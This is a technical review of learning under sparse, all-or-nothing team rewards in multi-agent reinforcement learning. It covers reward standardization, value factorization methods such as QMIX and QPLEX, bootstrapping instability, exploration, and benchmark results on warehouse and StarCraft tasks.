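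If learners judge each action by the best reward it has earned, the size of the success reward hardly matters. In the six-agent climb game, it would only have to exceed 3, and adding agents would not raise that threshold. The rule works less well when rewards are random, because a mediocre action that was lucky once keeps its high score forever. Wei and Luke's lenient learners therefore ignore most low rewards at first and gradually count more of them, so that they end up using averages. In their comparison, this method ranked first on a version of the climb game with fully random rewards, though no method solved it completely. On the original climb game, ordinary Q-learning ranked sixth of seven methods.

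*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists lenient learning among a series of optimistic methods that includes recent policy-gradient algorithms. It criticizes most of them for introducing optimism in ad hoc ways, such as using different learning rates for results that are better or worse than expected, and looks for a common basis in the mathematics of risk-seeking.

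### What standardization does to a rare success

Standardizing a set of rewards means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose a team earns S with probability p and nothing otherwise. The average is pS and the standard deviation is S√(p(1 − p)). A success then scores

(S − pS) / (S√(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p)/p)

and a failure scores −√(p/(1 − p)). The reward S has cancelled out, and only the probability of success matters. For agents who choose at random, the scores are (computed):

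| Game | Probability of success | Score of a success | Score of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse dispersion, 6 agents | 20/64 | 1.48 | −0.67 |
| Platonia dilemma, 6 agents | 6/64 | 3.11 | −0.32 |
| Pump, 6 technicians | 1/64 | 7.94 | −0.13 |
| Pump, 12 technicians | 1/4,096 | 63.99 | −0.02 |

If the average and standard deviation come from a large fixed sample, standardization multiplies every reward by the same positive number and adds the same constant. This cannot change which joint action has the highest estimate, so the Platonia team still stays silent. But it makes a softmax team's behaviour independent of the reward's units. With complete pairs at temperature 1, the team in the sparse dispersion game would split perfectly 42% of the time, whether the original reward was 1, 3 or 30 (computed).

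In tasks with many steps, both the values a learner has to predict and their scale change as the team improves. PopArt, a method from 2016, keeps running estimates of the values' average and spread and trains the network on standardized values. Whenever those estimates change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in the original units stay the same. MAPPO, a multi-agent algorithm from 2021, adopted this kind of value normalization. Papoudakis and colleagues included reward standardization as an option in their software for comparing multi-agent algorithms. In 2026, Hao and colleagues described normalizing rewards or values as part of ordinary practice.

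Normalization can also be applied to how agents learn to choose actions. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* examines teams that learn from a fixed dataset, using value functions that combine the agents' individual values non-linearly. The estimated values can drift upwards during training, which makes the policy updates larger even if the differences in value between good and bad actions stay the same. Normalizing the values in the policy update kept the updates bounded without changing how the value function is trained.

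Value normalization keeps the numbers in a convenient range, but it does not enable a value function to store anything more.

### Standardizing within small groups

Many language models now learn without a value function. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes GRPO, a widely used method for this. The model produces a group of responses to each prompt, and training standardizes their rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Responses with rewards above the mean become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation has often made training more stable and efficient, although the reason was unclear.

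With small groups, standardization is no longer just a change of units, because each group has its own average and standard deviation. If all attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the learner learns nothing from that group. If six technicians flip coins, 88% of groups of eight attempts contain no working pump. With twelve technicians, the figure is 99.8% (computed).

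The score also has an upper limit. A success scores highest when it is the only one in its group, and in a group of G attempts that score is √(G − 1). The technicians' working pump would score 7.94 under global standardization but at most 2.65 in a group of eight.

This limit can cancel the effect of a larger success reward. Suppose each agent in the climb game starts by choosing at random, then adjusts its own probabilities using rewards standardized within groups of eight attempts. If only one attempt in a group earns a non-zero reward, it scores 2.65 whether it earned 3, 6 or 6,000. Safe outcomes are 64 times as common as successes, and no success can score more than the limit, so the first update favours the safe actions on average, however large the success reward (computed). Under a global standardization, a success reward above 96 would have been enough to reverse this.

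Through a related effect, a small bonus can determine the whole update. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies language-model agents that receive an extra reward, s, for their predictions. A designer would normally keep this bonus small by multiplying it by a small number λ. But in a group where every attempt fails, the bonus may be the only part of the reward that varies. Standardization then divides λs by λ times the standard deviation of s, so λ cancels out.

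The size of the group also matters. The software in these experiments standardized over all the individual steps in a group, up to about 200, rather than over its four or so complete attempts. The computed limit on a score is 1.7 with four attempts and 14.1 with 200 steps. The measured scores reached between 5 and 9. These experiments used single agents, but the cancellation is simple algebra and would also occur with a team reward.

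### One standard for the whole team?

When a team consists of several language models, the designer also has to decide which models' rewards to standardize together. *Dr. MAS* (2026) considers teams whose members have different jobs, such as searching for information and writing the answer. Some agents may consistently receive rewards above the overall average and others below it. If the designer standardizes all rewards with the same average and standard deviation, the higher-reward agents get mostly positive scores and the others mostly negative ones, however good their individual actions are. This makes the updates noisier and can destabilize training, so *Dr. MAS* standardizes each agent's rewards using that agent's own average and standard deviation.

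This would change nothing in the one-shot games. Every agent acts once per attempt and receives the same team reward, so all agents have the same average reward and standard deviation. The method helps only where the agents' rewards differ, such as when some agents act more often in episodes that go well. It also doesn't divide the credit for a single team reward among the agents.

Separate standardization has its own drawback, which is easiest to see when the team members are parts of a single model. In *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide a language model's parameters into blocks, make random changes to one block at a time, and reward the changes that improve the model's answers. They standardize the rewards for all blocks together, because separate standardization would rescale each block's update and lose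 the blocks' relative contributions. A block that hardly affects the answers would get scores as large as those of a block that affects them a lot.

The two choices are compatible. In the parameter experiment, every block faces the same tasks and reward, so a difference in spread between blocks is informative. In a team whose members have different jobs, a difference in average reward may reflect only the job. Neither choice helps when the rewards in a batch are practically identical, as they are when every attempt at an all-or-nothing task fails. Wang and colleagues skip the update in that case.

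## Do richer value functions or better training data remove the error?

Rescaling a reward changes the size of the estimates but doesn't let the value function represent anything more. To get a better estimate, a designer has to change the value function or its training data.

### Larger factors

In the Platonia dilemma, a team of six earns 6 if exactly one agent sends, and learners with pairs or triples rate "nobody sends" highest. Castellini and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of four and five. Only groups of five reproduced the reward correctly, and only under the factored rule. The exact fits for complete groups show how the estimate improves (computed):

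| Size of groups | Nobody sends (reward 0) | One agent sends (reward 6) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three | 5.63 | 3.00 | 1.69 |
| Four | 2.81 | 3.94 | 1.16 |
| Five | 0.56 | 5.44 | 0.32 |

With complete groups of four, the learner already ranks a single sender first, but it still badly overestimates the value of silence. Castellini and colleagues list complete and overlapping groups of five as two successful designs. With six agents they are the same design, because only six groups of five exist and the overlapping version uses all six.

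The mixture of experts fails even with groups of five. If no member of a group sends, the team earns 3 on average, because the sixth agent sends half the time. If one member sends, the average is also 3. Silence and a single sender therefore get the same estimate (computed), and the trained networks ranked silence among the best joint actions.

Factors this large need more entries than a full table of joint actions, so factoring no longer saves space. Six groups of five have 192 entries, three times the number of joint actions. In a team of twelve, the exact fit ranks a single sender first only when the groups have at least eight members, which takes 126,720 entries for 4,096 joint actions (computed).

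In the penalty game, the trained networks failed even with groups of four and five, rating the cautious outcome, where everyone chooses C, above the two best joint actions. These value functions can represent the correct choice, since their exact fits put the two best joint actions first (computed). With complete groups of four, the exact fit gives "all A" and "all B" 2.00 and nothing else more than 1.21. With groups of five, it gives them 4.93, against 3.23 for "all C". The likely cause of the failure is unfinished training, since the networks with triples also missed their exact fit in this game.

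### Coordination graphs

A few well-chosen factors can do better than a complete set of small ones. In the game Aloha, agents on a grid of islands each decide whether to send a radio message. A message that gets through earns the team 2, and one that collides with a neighbour's loses it 1. The reward is therefore a sum of one term per island, each depending only on the actions of that island and its neighbours. With twelve islands, Castellini and colleagues gave a learner these twelve factors, and it ranked all 4,096 joint actions correctly with an error of 0.00. A learner with a factor for every group of three agents, 220 in all, had an error of 0.81 and found only one of the two best joint actions.

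A coordination graph records which agents share a factor. An all-or-nothing reward usually has no useful graph, because the effect of each agent's choice depends on the choices of all the others.

*Deep Coordination Graphs*, by Boehmer and colleagues, uses a single network for all the factors, which leaves less to learn, and tells them apart by a learned description of the input. But the estimate is still a sum of factor terms, so with pairs it can fit a one-shot game no better than complete pairs do. Choosing actions also becomes harder, because agents can't simply maximize their own terms. One solution is max-sum, in which agents exchange messages about what their actions are worth until the values settle. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves that pairwise terms cannot represent some cooperative tasks, and the proof applies to these graphs too.

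### Joint learners in larger teams

To see how joint learners cope with larger teams, Castellini and colleagues gave every learner the same 100,000 examples of the dense dispersion game:

| Agents | Examples per joint action | Error, joint learner | Error, complete pairs | Best splits found, joint learner | Best splits found, complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,563 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
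| 9 | 195 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 162 of 252 | 252 of 252 |
| 12 | 24 | 19.48 | 0.17 | 210 of 924 | 924 of 924 |

With nine agents, the joint learner's top choice was still a best split in every run, but with twelve it had hardly started to learn. A value function that is zero everywhere would have an error of 22.8, and a random ranking would find about 208 of the best splits (computed). The joint learner's squared error on the best splits was 31.72, which implies that it estimated a reward of 6 as about 0.4.

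More training would reduce this error, but each additional agent doubles the number of joint actions. With twenty agents, 100,000 examples cover less than a tenth of the joint actions.

### Monotonic mixing

QMIX, a method from 2018, keeps one term per agent but replaces the sum with a more flexible function, Q(a) = f(q₁(a₁), …, qₙ(aₙ)). A mixing network with non-negative weights computes f, so raising one agent's term never lowers the team's estimate. Each agent can therefore still choose its action by maximizing its own term.

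A monotonic value function removes the error completely for the pump with six broken parts. The all-or-nothing contract pays 6 × max(0, repairs − 5), which never falls when a technician makes another repair, so a monotonic function can represent it exactly. The additive learner values a running pump at 0.66.

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, describe what such functions cannot represent: tasks in which the order of an agent's own actions depends on what the others do. The dispersion game and the Platonia dilemma are both of this kind. Their least-squares monotonic fits under uniform sampling are (computed):

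- In the sparse dispersion game, the estimate is 1.43 whenever at least three agents choose one particular option, say option 1, and 0 otherwise. Every agent's own term favours option 1, so all six choose it and earn nothing.
- In the Platonia dilemma, silence and a single sender both get 5.14. Every agent's own term favours idling, so nobody sends.

The dispersion fit has an error of 1.47, close to the 1.41 of complete pairs, which choose correctly. Another monotonic function gives one perfect split its exact value of 3, but its error is slightly higher, at 1.56. Since training takes small steps, a real network might end up near either function.

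In *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, Wang and colleagues tested trained networks on a game with two agents and three actions. The agents earn 8 if both take the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The last two columns show QPLEX and QTRAN, two more flexible methods.

| Choices | Payoff | VDN (additive) | QMIX | QPLEX | QTRAN |
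|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the first action | 8 | −6.23 | −7.98 | 7.98 | 8.00 |
| Only one does | −12 | −4.90 | −7.98 | about −12.1 | −12.00 |
| Neither does | 0 | −3.57 | 0.00 | about 0 | 0.00 |

VDN and QMIX both steer the agents away from the best outcome. To check whether the networks were too small, Wang and colleagues enlarged them to about as many parameters as QPLEX. The estimates for the best outcome hardly changed; they were −6.24 and −8.03, respectively.

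No amount of training could help VDN, because its estimates match the exact additive fit. QMIX's failure is less clear-cut, because the network reached a worse fit than its design allows. Its estimates have a total squared error of about 320 over the nine joint actions. A monotonic function that gives 8 to the best joint action and −6 to the other eight has an error of only 288 and leads to the correct choice (computed). Rashid and colleagues use the same game to show that the best monotonic fit can lead to the wrong choice, but the fit they print has an error of 400, so it isn't the best one.

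Their general claim is still right. *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) makes the game harder by paying 6 when both agents take the second action or both take the third. The best monotonic fit that still favours the first action now has an error of 486, while one that favours another action has an error of 344 (computed), so the least-squares fit itself favours the wrong action.

### Requiring only that the choices agree

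Monotonic mixing is stricter than necessary. Agents can choose separately as long as their individual best choices together form the team's best joint action, a condition called Individual-Global-Max (IGM). Additive and monotonic functions always satisfy it, but so do many others.

QTRAN (2019) learns an unrestricted estimate of the team's value and adds two penalties that push the individual choices to agree with it, so the agreement is only approximate.

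QPLEX builds the rule into the network. Each agent's term is split into the value of its best action and an advantage, which is 0 for that action and zero or negative for the others. The team's estimate is

Q(a) = V + Σᵢ λᵢ(a) Aᵢ(aᵢ), with every λᵢ(a) > 0

where V is the sum of the agents' best values and Aᵢ is agent i's advantage. The positive weights λᵢ can depend on the whole joint action. In the sparse dispersion game, QPLEX could take one perfect split as its reference and set V to 3. If one agent then switches, a large weight brings the estimate down to 0. If two agents switch and the split is perfect again, tiny weights keep the estimate as close to 3 as we like. So the sparse reward can be stored almost exactly, and the agents have a single split to aim for.

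These designs solve the representation problem, but the weights now depend on the whole joint action, and the network has to learn them from examples. Wang and colleagues found that a larger weighting network learned the harder matrix game faster. They still used a small one for combat tasks in the video game StarCraft II, because complex networks are difficult to train efficiently.

Across 17 of these tasks, QPLEX's median win rate was on average at least 10 percentage points above that of the other methods. QTRAN did worst, although it had solved the matrix games. Wang and colleagues suggest that its approximate agreement does harm when the agents' own choices generate the training data. These results are from 2020, and research on monotonic designs has continued. In 2026, *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* looks for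 ways to escape the wrong choices these designs lead to.

### Training data close to a success

A designer can also keep a simple value function and train it on data that make it more accurate where it matters. This can work because both averages in the formula that Wang and colleagues derived for additive learners depend on how the other agents behave in the data. The formula subtracts only (n − 1)/n of the overall average, whereas Wang and colleagues note that a classic method of assigning credit subtracts all of it. If every joint action earned the same reward, the classic method would give each agent zero credit, while the additive learner would give each agent 1/n of the reward, so its terms would add up to the correct total.

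In the climb game with uniform data, the additive learner favours the first action only if the success reward is above 96. If each agent instead takes the first action in more than 47% of the examples, a success reward of 6 is enough (computed).

Wang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a learner that alternates between collecting data and refitting its additive value function. While collecting data, the learner follows its current best choices, except that each agent explores at random with a small probability. If that probability is small enough and the task has only one optimal policy, at least one set of value estimates both leads to the optimal choices and does not change when the learner refits. The data are then nearly on-policy, meaning that they come from almost the same behaviour that the learner is evaluating.

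The theorem guarantees that a good resting point exists, not that training reaches it from any start. It also doesn't cover the Platonia dilemma, which has six optimal joint actions, or the dispersion game, which has twenty. We can work out the Platonia case directly, though. Suppose the data cluster around "only agent 1 sends", and each agent departs from this plan independently with the same probability. An additive learner then keeps to the plan if that probability is below 1/6. At 5%, its estimates are (computed):

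| Joint action | Reward | Additive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Only agent 1 sends | 6 | 5.76 |
| Nobody sends | 0 | 2.33 |
| Only agent 2 sends | 6 | −2.12 |

The learner values the outcome it keeps seeing almost correctly, at the cost of a large error on an equally good one.

Getting there is harder. Under uniform sampling, the first fit favours idling for every agent, so few agents send in the next round of data. In those data, an agent that sends usually brings success, so the next fit favours sending for every agent. Once nearly all of them send, idling is slightly better. A learner that refits completely each time would therefore alternate forever between no senders and six (computed). Gradual training can break this cycle because chance makes the agents differ. Castellini and colleagues point out that the first agent to send successfully will then send more often.

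### Why one test found no benefit

When Castellini and colleagues used the learners' estimates to guide the sampling, with a softmax rule at temperature 1, the results were much the same as with uniform sampling. The additive learner still couldn't identify the best splits. The researchers concluded that a method that does badly on uniform data is unlikely to do better when the sampling changes during training.

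This conclusion is too broad. The test covered only the six-agent dense dispersion game. In that game, uniform data give the additive learner a flat estimate, so the softmax rule keeps sampling uniformly. At temperature 1, small departures from uniform sampling die out. If training is gradual, a slight lean towards one perfect split grows only when the temperature is below about 0.19 (computed). The threshold is the same in the sparse game, because both games have the same weights for pairs. The additive learner therefore had little chance to improve in this test, and the result doesn't contradict the theorem about nearly on-policy data.

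### Weighted QMIX

A designer can also leave the data alone and change how much each joint action counts in the fit. Rashid and colleagues argue that QMIX chooses wrongly mainly because it gives equal importance to errors on all joint actions. They propose two sets of weights:

- Central weighting gives full weight to the best joint action and a smaller weight α to all others.
- Optimistic weighting gives full weight to every joint action that the current estimate undervalues, since any of these might be the best, and α to the rest.

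With either method, a small enough α provably makes the monotonic fit rank the best joint action highest. In the harder matrix game, central weighting with α = 0.1 reduces the error of the fit that ranks the first action highest from 486 to 48.6. Every monotonic fit that ranks a different joint action highest then has an error above 65, so the lowest-error fit is the correct one (computed).

Wang and colleagues observe that central weighting makes the data nearly on-policy. Like on-policy data, it can correct the team's choice without making the whole estimate accurate, and errors on less important joint actions may even grow.

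Central weighting is difficult because the learner must already know which joint action is best. Weighted QMIX therefore trains a second, unrestricted value function to evaluate the joint action that the monotonic function selects. This works in theory if the second function becomes exact. In *QPLEX*'s StarCraft comparison, weighted QMIX did better than QMIX on some tasks but about the same overall.

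### Networks that take the joint action as input

The second value function in weighted QMIX isn't factored, and it doesn't need a separate output for every joint action. A network can take all the agents' choices as input and output a single estimate. Castellini and colleagues mention MADDPG, a method whose value networks also take the other agents' actions as input.

Such a network can store the sparse dispersion reward with only three hidden units. If k agents choose option 1, the reward is exactly

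3 × [max(0, k − 2) − 2 max(0, k − 3) + max(0, k − 4)]

Training may not find this function. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe and colleagues (2023) studied networks that learn functions of two-valued inputs when some combinations of inputs never appear in training. Several kinds of network tended to learn the lowest-degree function that fits the data, which uses products of many inputs only where the data require them.

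If a network learned smaller products first, it would reach the pairwise fit before it fit the sparse reward. For a while, its estimate would have the same shape as the estimate for the dense reward. But unlike a pairwise learner, the network could remove the error with further training if it had examples of every joint action.

When training examples are missing, the preference for low-degree functions can do lasting harm. If a network has seen every joint action in the Platonia dilemma except silence, the lowest-degree function that fits those 63 rewards gives silence a value of 36, six times the highest reward in the game (computed). A team that trusted this estimate would stay silent, though trying silence once would show that the estimate is wrong.

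This is a prediction about team rewards, not an experimental result. Abbe and colleagues studied logical functions, and Castellini and colleagues gave their networks a constant input, so their experiments don't show whether a network that takes the joint action as input represents a sparse team reward as if it were denser.

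## What happens when a task has many steps and success is rare?

In the sparse dispersion game, a learner that tries 100,000 random joint actions succeeds more than 31,000 times. In most team tasks, however, the agents have to take many steps before they get any reward, and a team that acts at random almost never succeeds.

### Rare joint actions and late rewards

A reward can be sparse across joint actions, meaning that only a few combinations of choices succeed at a given moment, as in the one-shot games. It can also be sparse over time, meaning that many steps pass before the team earns anything. A single robot crossing a maze faces only sparsity over time.

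The two kinds multiply when a team has to coordinate several times in a row and earns nothing until the end. The table shows how often six agents who choose at random would succeed (computed):

| Game | One round | Three rounds in a row | Five rounds in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse dispersion | 31% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Platonia dilemma | 9% | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 138,000 |
| Pump | 1 in 64 | 1 in 262,000 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
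| Climb game, best outcome | 1 in 729 | 1 in 387 million | 1 in 206 trillion |

If the team earned a reward after every round, three rounds would be no harder than one, because each round would supply its own examples.

Until the first success, every observed reward is zero, so the data look the same as data from a task with no reward. Additive, pairwise and joint learners all fit these data best by predicting zero, so a richer value function does not help at this stage.

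Many learners explore with an ε-greedy rule. Each agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. This can make a joint success even rarer. Suppose the agents in the climb game have settled on the safe outcome and ε is 10%. To find the best outcome, all six must explore at the same time and pick the first action. That happens once in 729 million attempts, compared with once in 729 if they all choose at random (computed).

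### How errors pass from later steps to earlier ones

In a task with many steps, a learner usually trains partly on its own estimates, a method called bootstrapping. Its target for a joint action is the reward it just received plus γ times its highest estimate for the next state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Bootstrapping lets the learner update its estimates before the task ends, but any error in a later estimate also enters the targets for earlier steps.

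A distortion that is harmless in one round can therefore grow over several. Suppose six agents play the sparse dispersion game three times in a row. Any miss ends the task with no reward, and a perfect split in the last round earns 3. Without discounting, a perfect split in any round is worth 3 if the team plays well afterwards. But under uniform sampling, complete pairs always estimate a perfect split at half its target, and the target in each earlier round is the next round's estimate. The estimate is therefore 1.5 in the last round, 0.75 in the second and 0.375 in the first (computed). Perfect splits still rank highest in every round. However, if one agent could end the task at the start for a sure reward of 0.4, the team would take it and give up the 3. With ten rounds, the first estimate would be only 0.003.

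Bootstrapping also causes trouble early in training, when the estimates for later steps are still arbitrary. *Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar, 2022) studied this in MAPPO, which trains agents with the help of a critic, a network that estimates how good a state is. Frequent rewards would soon correct the critic's initial estimates, but when rewards are rare, the training targets consist mostly of those estimates. Factors do not contribute to this instability, because MAPPO's critic estimates the value of the state as a whole.

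To steady the critic, Mehta and colleagues divided some of its weight matrices by their largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch an input. They tested this on StarCraft II battles in which the agents earned rewards only for kills, deaths and the final result, not for damage. The change improved results on two of three maps. In a simulated warehouse, it mainly made training a little faster.

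### A task in which the values grow without bound

Wang and colleagues used a small task to show that bootstrapping can fail completely with a limited value function. Two agents start in a state where, at each step, the team earns 1 if both choose their first action and nothing otherwise. They stay there unless both choose their second action, which moves them permanently to a state without rewards. The best plan is to choose the first action every time, which is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

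Let V be the learner's current estimate for the best joint action in the good state. Its estimates for the other state shrink to zero, so we can leave them out. With uniform data, the additive learner's targets and its fit to them are:

| Choices | Target | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both first | 1 + γV | 0.75 + 1.25γV |
| One first, one second | γV | 0.25 + 0.75γV |
| Both second | 0 | −0.25 + 0.25γV |

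The new estimate for the best joint action is therefore 0.75 + 1.25γV. Each round of fitting multiplies the old estimate by 1.25γ, which is more than 1 when γ exceeds 4/5. With an exact value function, each round would instead shrink the error by a factor of γ. If γ is 0.9 and V starts at zero, the estimate passes the true value of 10 in the ninth round and reaches about 780,000 after 100 rounds (computed).

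Wang and colleagues prove that the estimates diverge in this way from any starting point. When they trained VDN on the task, its values also grew without bound. They note that designers usually set γ to 0.95 or 0.99, well above the threshold.

The divergence comes from the rule for leaving the good state, not from the sparse reward, which contributes only the 0.75. That rule is also all-or-nothing, since the rewards end only if both agents choose their second action. If the team instead earned a dense reward of 0.5 for each agent that chose its first action, the new estimate would be 1 + 1.25γV, which grows by the same factor (computed).

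The agents also keep choosing correctly in the good state, because each agent's estimate for its first action stays higher than its estimate for its second. The damage would appear in a larger task, where a team would give up almost any other reward to reach a state whose estimated value had grown extremely large.

Less random data prevent the divergence. If each agent chooses its second action with probability e, the growth factor is γ(1 + e²), which follows from the same formula for additive learners. Under an ε-greedy rule that favours the first action, e is half of ε, and the estimates settle at these values (computed):

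| ε | γ = 0.9 (true value 10) | γ = 0.99 (true value 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (uniform data) | no limit | no limit |
| 10% | 10.2 | 133 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 100.2 |

Training was also stable in the simulations by Wang and colleagues when ε was 10% or 1%. They also prove that a learner converges to the correct values from any start if its value function can represent everything the IGM condition allows and the data include every joint action.

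For an additive learner, a small ε keeps the values stable but makes a rare joint success much harder to find.

### Robots in a warehouse

The Multi-Robot Warehouse, or RWARE, is a common test with rewards that are sparse over time. Robots on a grid must find a requested shelf, carry it to a workstation and later return it. The team earns a reward only for a completed delivery, and each robot sees only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it.

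Papoudakis and colleagues ran nine algorithms on three versions of this task in 2020 and 2021. The table gives the average total reward per episode at each algorithm's best point in training:

| Algorithm | Training steps | Tiny, 2 robots | Tiny, 4 robots | Small, 4 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 40 million | 21.16 | 49.42 | 27.00 |
| IPPO | 40 million | 20.22 | 31.82 | 19.78 |
| MAA2C | 40 million | 8.38 | 32.50 | 10.30 |
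| IA2C | 40 million | 8.18 | 26.34 | 6.54 |
| COMA | 40 million | 0.48 | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| MADDPG | 4 million | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Independent Q-learning | 4 million | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| VDN | 4 million | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| QMIX | 4 million | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The table doesn't establish Papoudakis and colleagues' conclusion that methods like VDN and QMIX need sufficiently dense rewards to learn how to divide a team's value among its agents. Independent Q-learning also fails, although it doesn't divide the team's value, and so do COMA and MADDPG, whose critics take all the agents' actions as input and don't have to add up separate terms.

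The four successful algorithms also all have critics that estimate the value of a state, or of what one agent has observed, rather than of actions. But they trained for ten times as many steps as every failing algorithm except COMA. Papoudakis and colleagues chose this ratio because those algorithms reuse old data and the successful ones do not. The ratio may be fair for comparing efficiency, but it gave VDN and QMIX far fewer chances to make a delivery by luck.

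The warehouse is also a weak test of whether a value function can represent an all-or-nothing team reward because, as Mehta and colleagues point out, one robot can complete a delivery without help. Coordination matters mostly because four robots can block each other in the narrow aisles.

A more recent result suggests that QMIX had not explored enough. In a student course project, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Warehouse Automation*, Allman, Thang and colleagues (2025) found that QMIX learned nothing in 2 million steps with its default settings. They then trained it for 20 million steps and reduced its random exploration over 5 million steps instead of 50,000. It scored 3.25 with two robots in the tiny warehouse, where random actions scored 0.05. With four robots in the small warehouse, it scored 2.10 after 30 million steps.

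These scores are still far below those MAPPO reached years earlier. Allman and colleagues also enlarged the training batches and the store of past experience, so longer exploration may not explain all of the improvement. They report that QMIX beat independent learning, but their version of IPPO scored at most 0.38, compared with about 20 in the earlier benchmark. QMIX's advantage probably had more to do with how they tuned IPPO than with the value of factoring.

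### Is it exploration or representation?

An experiment has to hold one of the two causes fixed to separate them. It can keep the value function the same and change how the agents explore, or keep the data the same and change the value function.

*Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced CMAE, a method that gives all agents the shared goal of reaching a state the team has rarely visited. CMAE trains separate exploration policies to reach that state, while the agents' ordinary policies still learn from the task's reward.

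CMAE chooses its goals using a few variables at a time. In one test task, two agents have to push a heavy box to a wall, and the box moves only if both push in the same direction at once. On a 15 × 15 grid, the agents and the box can be arranged in over 11 million ways, but the reward depends only on the box, which has 225 possible positions. CMAE solved the sparse version of this task in every run, whereas ordinary Q-learning never did.

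Shared goals help much less in a one-shot game than in a task with many steps. Agents in the climb game that tried the joint actions systematically would find the best one after 365 attempts on average, instead of 729 when choosing at random (computed). In a task with many steps, random moves may never bring the team near the reward, so deliberately heading somewhere new helps far more.

For their StarCraft II tests, Liu and colleagues combined CMAE with QMIX and compared it with QMIX using ordinary exploration. They also tried QMIX with a bonus for visiting rarely seen states. Each battle had a dense version, with rewards along the way, and a sparse one that gave a reward only at the end. The table shows the percentage of battles won:

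| Battle | Reward | QMIX | QMIX with bonus | QMIX with CMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | Dense | 97.9 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| 3m | Sparse | 0.0 | 11.7 | 47.7 |
| 2m_vs_1z | Dense | 97.1 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| 2m_vs_1z | Sparse | 0.0 | 19.8 | 44.3 |
| 3s_vs_5z | Dense | 75.0 | 78.1 | 81.3 |
| 3s_vs_5z | Sparse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Exploration was a large part of the problem. With the same value function and the same sparse reward, better exploration raises the win rate in the first battle from 0 to 47.7%. The dense results are weaker evidence. They show that QMIX can represent values that lead to victory, but the values for a dense reward may be easier to represent than those for a sparse one.

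Exploration may not have been the whole problem. In that battle, CMAE's results varied widely across its five runs, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, and their average was only half of the result with the dense reward. In the hardest battle, the agents can win only by scattering their enemies and fighting them one by one. No method found this tactic with the sparse reward, so we can't tell whether QMIX could have stored the tactic's value.

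Wang and colleagues ran the opposite kind of experiment. They recorded everything VDN agents experienced while learning nine StarCraft II tasks, then trained new learners on these fixed recordings. Since every learner received the same data, exploration could not explain any difference in their results. QPLEX and QTRAN, which have richer value functions, did well, and VDN did poorly even though another VDN learner had collected the data. This is good evidence of a representation problem, but the usual reward in these tasks is dense, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harder a sparse reward would make the problem.

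The one-shot dispersion game is still the cleanest test of representation for sparse rewards. No study here gives several value functions the same recordings of a long task with a sparse team reward and enough successes.

### Subgoals that earn nothing

The number of rewarded moments is a poor guide to how hard a task is. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) define reward density as the share of a task's possible transitions that earn more than the usual reward, which is typically zero. They took a small map with 101 transitions, 3 of them rewarded, and removed up to four unrewarded ones. This raised the density from 3/101 to as much as 3/97, but random exploration reached the exit less often. The example shows that density doesn't measure whether agents can get to the reward, though the change in density is too small to show that denser rewards are harmful.

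Molinghen and Lenaerts focus on steps that a team cannot avoid. They model a task as a network of states joined by transitions. A bottleneck is a smallest set of transitions whose removal would cut every route from the start to the goal. If none of the transitions in a bottleneck earns a reward, it has zero-incentive dynamics, and the team has to pass through it without any signal that doing so was useful.

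Molinghen and Lenaerts used a grid with coloured lasers as their test. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. The team earns 1 for each gem collected and each agent that reaches the exit, and loses 1 if an agent dies. Passing a laser earns nothing. On a map with four agents and three lasers, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX all failed to learn the task. So did MASER and HAVEN, two methods designed to find subgoals by themselves. When the zero-incentive dynamics were removed, MASER and HAVEN completed the task easily.

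QPLEX fails even though its value function can represent almost any team reward, so a limited value function is unlikely to be the main obstacle here. When a subgoal earns no reward, even a flexible learner has nothing to learn from reaching it.

In another experiment, Molinghen and Lenaerts gave VDN agents a bonus the first time each agent crossed each laser. They used potential shaping so that the bonus would not change the best policy, and delivered it either immediately or up to four steps later. The agents learned better policies when the bonus came sooner, although the reward density was the same in every case. Even a delay of a few steps gives the agents time to take other actions, which makes it harder to tell which action earned the bonus.

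### Teams of language models that earn a reward only for success

Some recent teams of language models learn from an almost purely all-or-nothing reward and have no value function to distort it. In Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, a team consists of several copies of one small model, which work at the same time and can send each other messages. The whole team receives

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the text allowance used)

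where S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A success therefore earns between 0.75 and 1, and a failure earns nothing.

Eight teams attempt each problem separately. Training standardizes their rewards within this group, as GRPO does, and gives every member of a team the same score. The model learns nothing from a group in which all eight teams fail, so it still needs at least one success.

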